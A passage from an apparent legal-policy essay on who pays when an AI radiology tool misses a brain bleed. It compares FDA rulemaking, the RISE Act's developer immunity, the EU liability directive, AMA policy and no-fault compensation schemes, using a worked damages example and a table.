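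A similar dispute has reached the FDA, which is considering whether AI-enabled medical devices need a new regulatory framework and has asked for comments on those that use generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because, the groups say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. According to Bettelheim, hospitals made a similar argument to the agency about monitoring, saying they struggle to find flaws in systems whose workings they cannot see.

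AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. It also opposes monitoring requirements that would apply regardless of a product's risk. The AMA also wants oversight based on risk, so the two groups may have some room to agree. A program that drafts appointment letters does not need the same monitoring as one that clears head scans.

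The hospitals are right that developers are better placed to monitor the AI's accuracy, because they can combine results from many sites. But only the hospital controls how long its radiologists spend on each scan, so monitoring only the AI's accuracy would miss problems with the human review.

The FDA cannot award damages, so its decision would affect injured patients indirectly. Monitoring data could help a patient prove what the developer knew, including how quickly radiologists were signing. But if the FDA required a more demanding review before sale, similar to premarket approval, developers could argue that federal law preempts patients' state-law claims. Patients might then have safer devices but find it harder to recover damages. New device rules would not apply to exempt decision support software.

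### Paying patients without finding fault

Another option is no-fault compensation, in which a public scheme pays patients for unexpected harm from medical care without requiring them to sue or prove negligence. Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for such a scheme, because a patient may not know whether to blame the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and investigating all three is slow and expensive.

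Since 1974, New Zealand has had a compensation scheme that covers all personal injuries, and people it covers cannot sue for damages. Between 1992 and 2005, patients harmed by treatment had to show a medical error. Now they need only show that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given their underlying condition. The scheme's staff collect the evidence and send a written decision, which the patient can appeal. Workers' levies and general taxation fund the scheme.

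The main attraction of no-fault compensation is that a patient's payment would not depend on whether the human review was nominal. Nobody would have to prove how long the radiologist looked or what the developer knew. Doctors and hospitals might also report errors more openly if they could not be sued for them, and those reports could reveal a weakness in detecting thin bleeds much sooner than occasional litigation would.

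Cost is the usual reason countries decide against such a scheme. If all 16 patients harmed each year under hurried review received $2 million, the scheme would pay $32 million a year for this one hospital's missed bleeds. If one in ten sued successfully under the present system, the total would be $3.2 million. Real schemes can pay less per injury and save on legal fees, but they would still pay many people who now receive nothing, which is their purpose.

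A missed diagnosis is also difficult for any such scheme. Illness or an accident caused the bleed, so the scheme's administrators would still have to decide what harm earlier treatment would have prevented. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that no-fault schemes require proof of something similar to causation.

They also note the objection that a no-fault scheme does less to deter carelessness. A legislature could partly address this by charging hospitals and developers a levy based on measured errors, including those their reviewers let through. The hospital would then have a financial reason to drop the ten-second limit even if no patient ever sued. New Zealand's scheme, which is funded by a levy on workers and by taxpayers, does not give hospitals that incentive.

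The United States already has a no-fault programme for vaccine injuries. In 1986, after years of lawsuits, Congress created a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines and later financed it with a tax on each dose. The same law provides that a manufacturer is not liable solely because it failed to warn the injured person directly. Congress removed the duty courts had imposed on Wyeth in *Davis* and *Reyes*, but it gave patients another source of compensation. The RISE Act would remove patients' claims against developers without setting up a fund.

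### Who would pay for the missed bleed

Suppose again that a jury would assign 60% of the fault to the radiologist, 15% to the hospital and 25% to the developer, and that the radiologist can pay at most $1 million. Each defendant pays only its own share.

If the RISE Act's immunity applies, the developer drops out of the case and the patient collects only $1.4 million from the radiologist and the hospital. The patient can prevent this by proving that the radiologist exercised no independent judgment. That argument is worth $400,000 to the patient and $500,000 to the developer, so both would spend heavily on it. The most important evidence would be the record of how long the radiologist had the scan open.

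Proving that the review was worthless could hurt the patient, because it also strengthens the case against the radiologist. If the jury then moved fault from the developer to a radiologist who cannot pay, the patient could win the argument about immunity and still collect less. A good lawyer would stress that the hospital imposed the limit and that the developer knew about it.

Now suppose the hospital is in the European Union, the developer put the AI on the market after 9 December 2026, and the damages are the same. The patient asks the court to order the developer to disclose its test results, which show that the AI misses 16% of thin bleeds and that a more cautious threshold would have halved the total misses. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.

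The developer's main argument is that it designed the AI for radiologists who read every scan the AI clears. That argument probably fails if the developer had usage records showing that radiologists were signing off in ten seconds, because hurried review was then foreseeable. The developer then owes the patient the full $2 million, however careless the radiologist and the hospital were. If national law lets it recover their shares, it gets $1 million from the radiologist and $0.3 million from the hospital, and pays the remaining $0.7 million itself.

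The AMA's policy would divide the loss differently if legislators adopted it and a court accepted that the hospital had made the AI compulsory. The radiologist would pay nothing. If the hospital and the developer split the loss in proportion to their original fault, the hospital would pay $0.75 million and the developer $1.25 million. On the earlier investment figures, a share that large would make it worthwhile for the hospital to pay for full readings.

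The table compares these results with present law, in millions of dollars. The first row assumes that the patient's design claim succeeds.

| Rule | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US law | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| RISE Act, developer immune | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| RISE Act, immunity fails because the review was nominal | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
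| EU directive | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| AMA policy, use of the AI compulsory | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

Under the European directive, the developer is liable only if the patient proves a defect, with or without the help of a presumption. If the court decides that a system with a 5% miss rate is as safe as people are entitled to expect, the developer owes nothing under the directive. The patient would then have to sue the radiologist and the hospital for negligence under national law, and the case would again centre on the ten-second limit.
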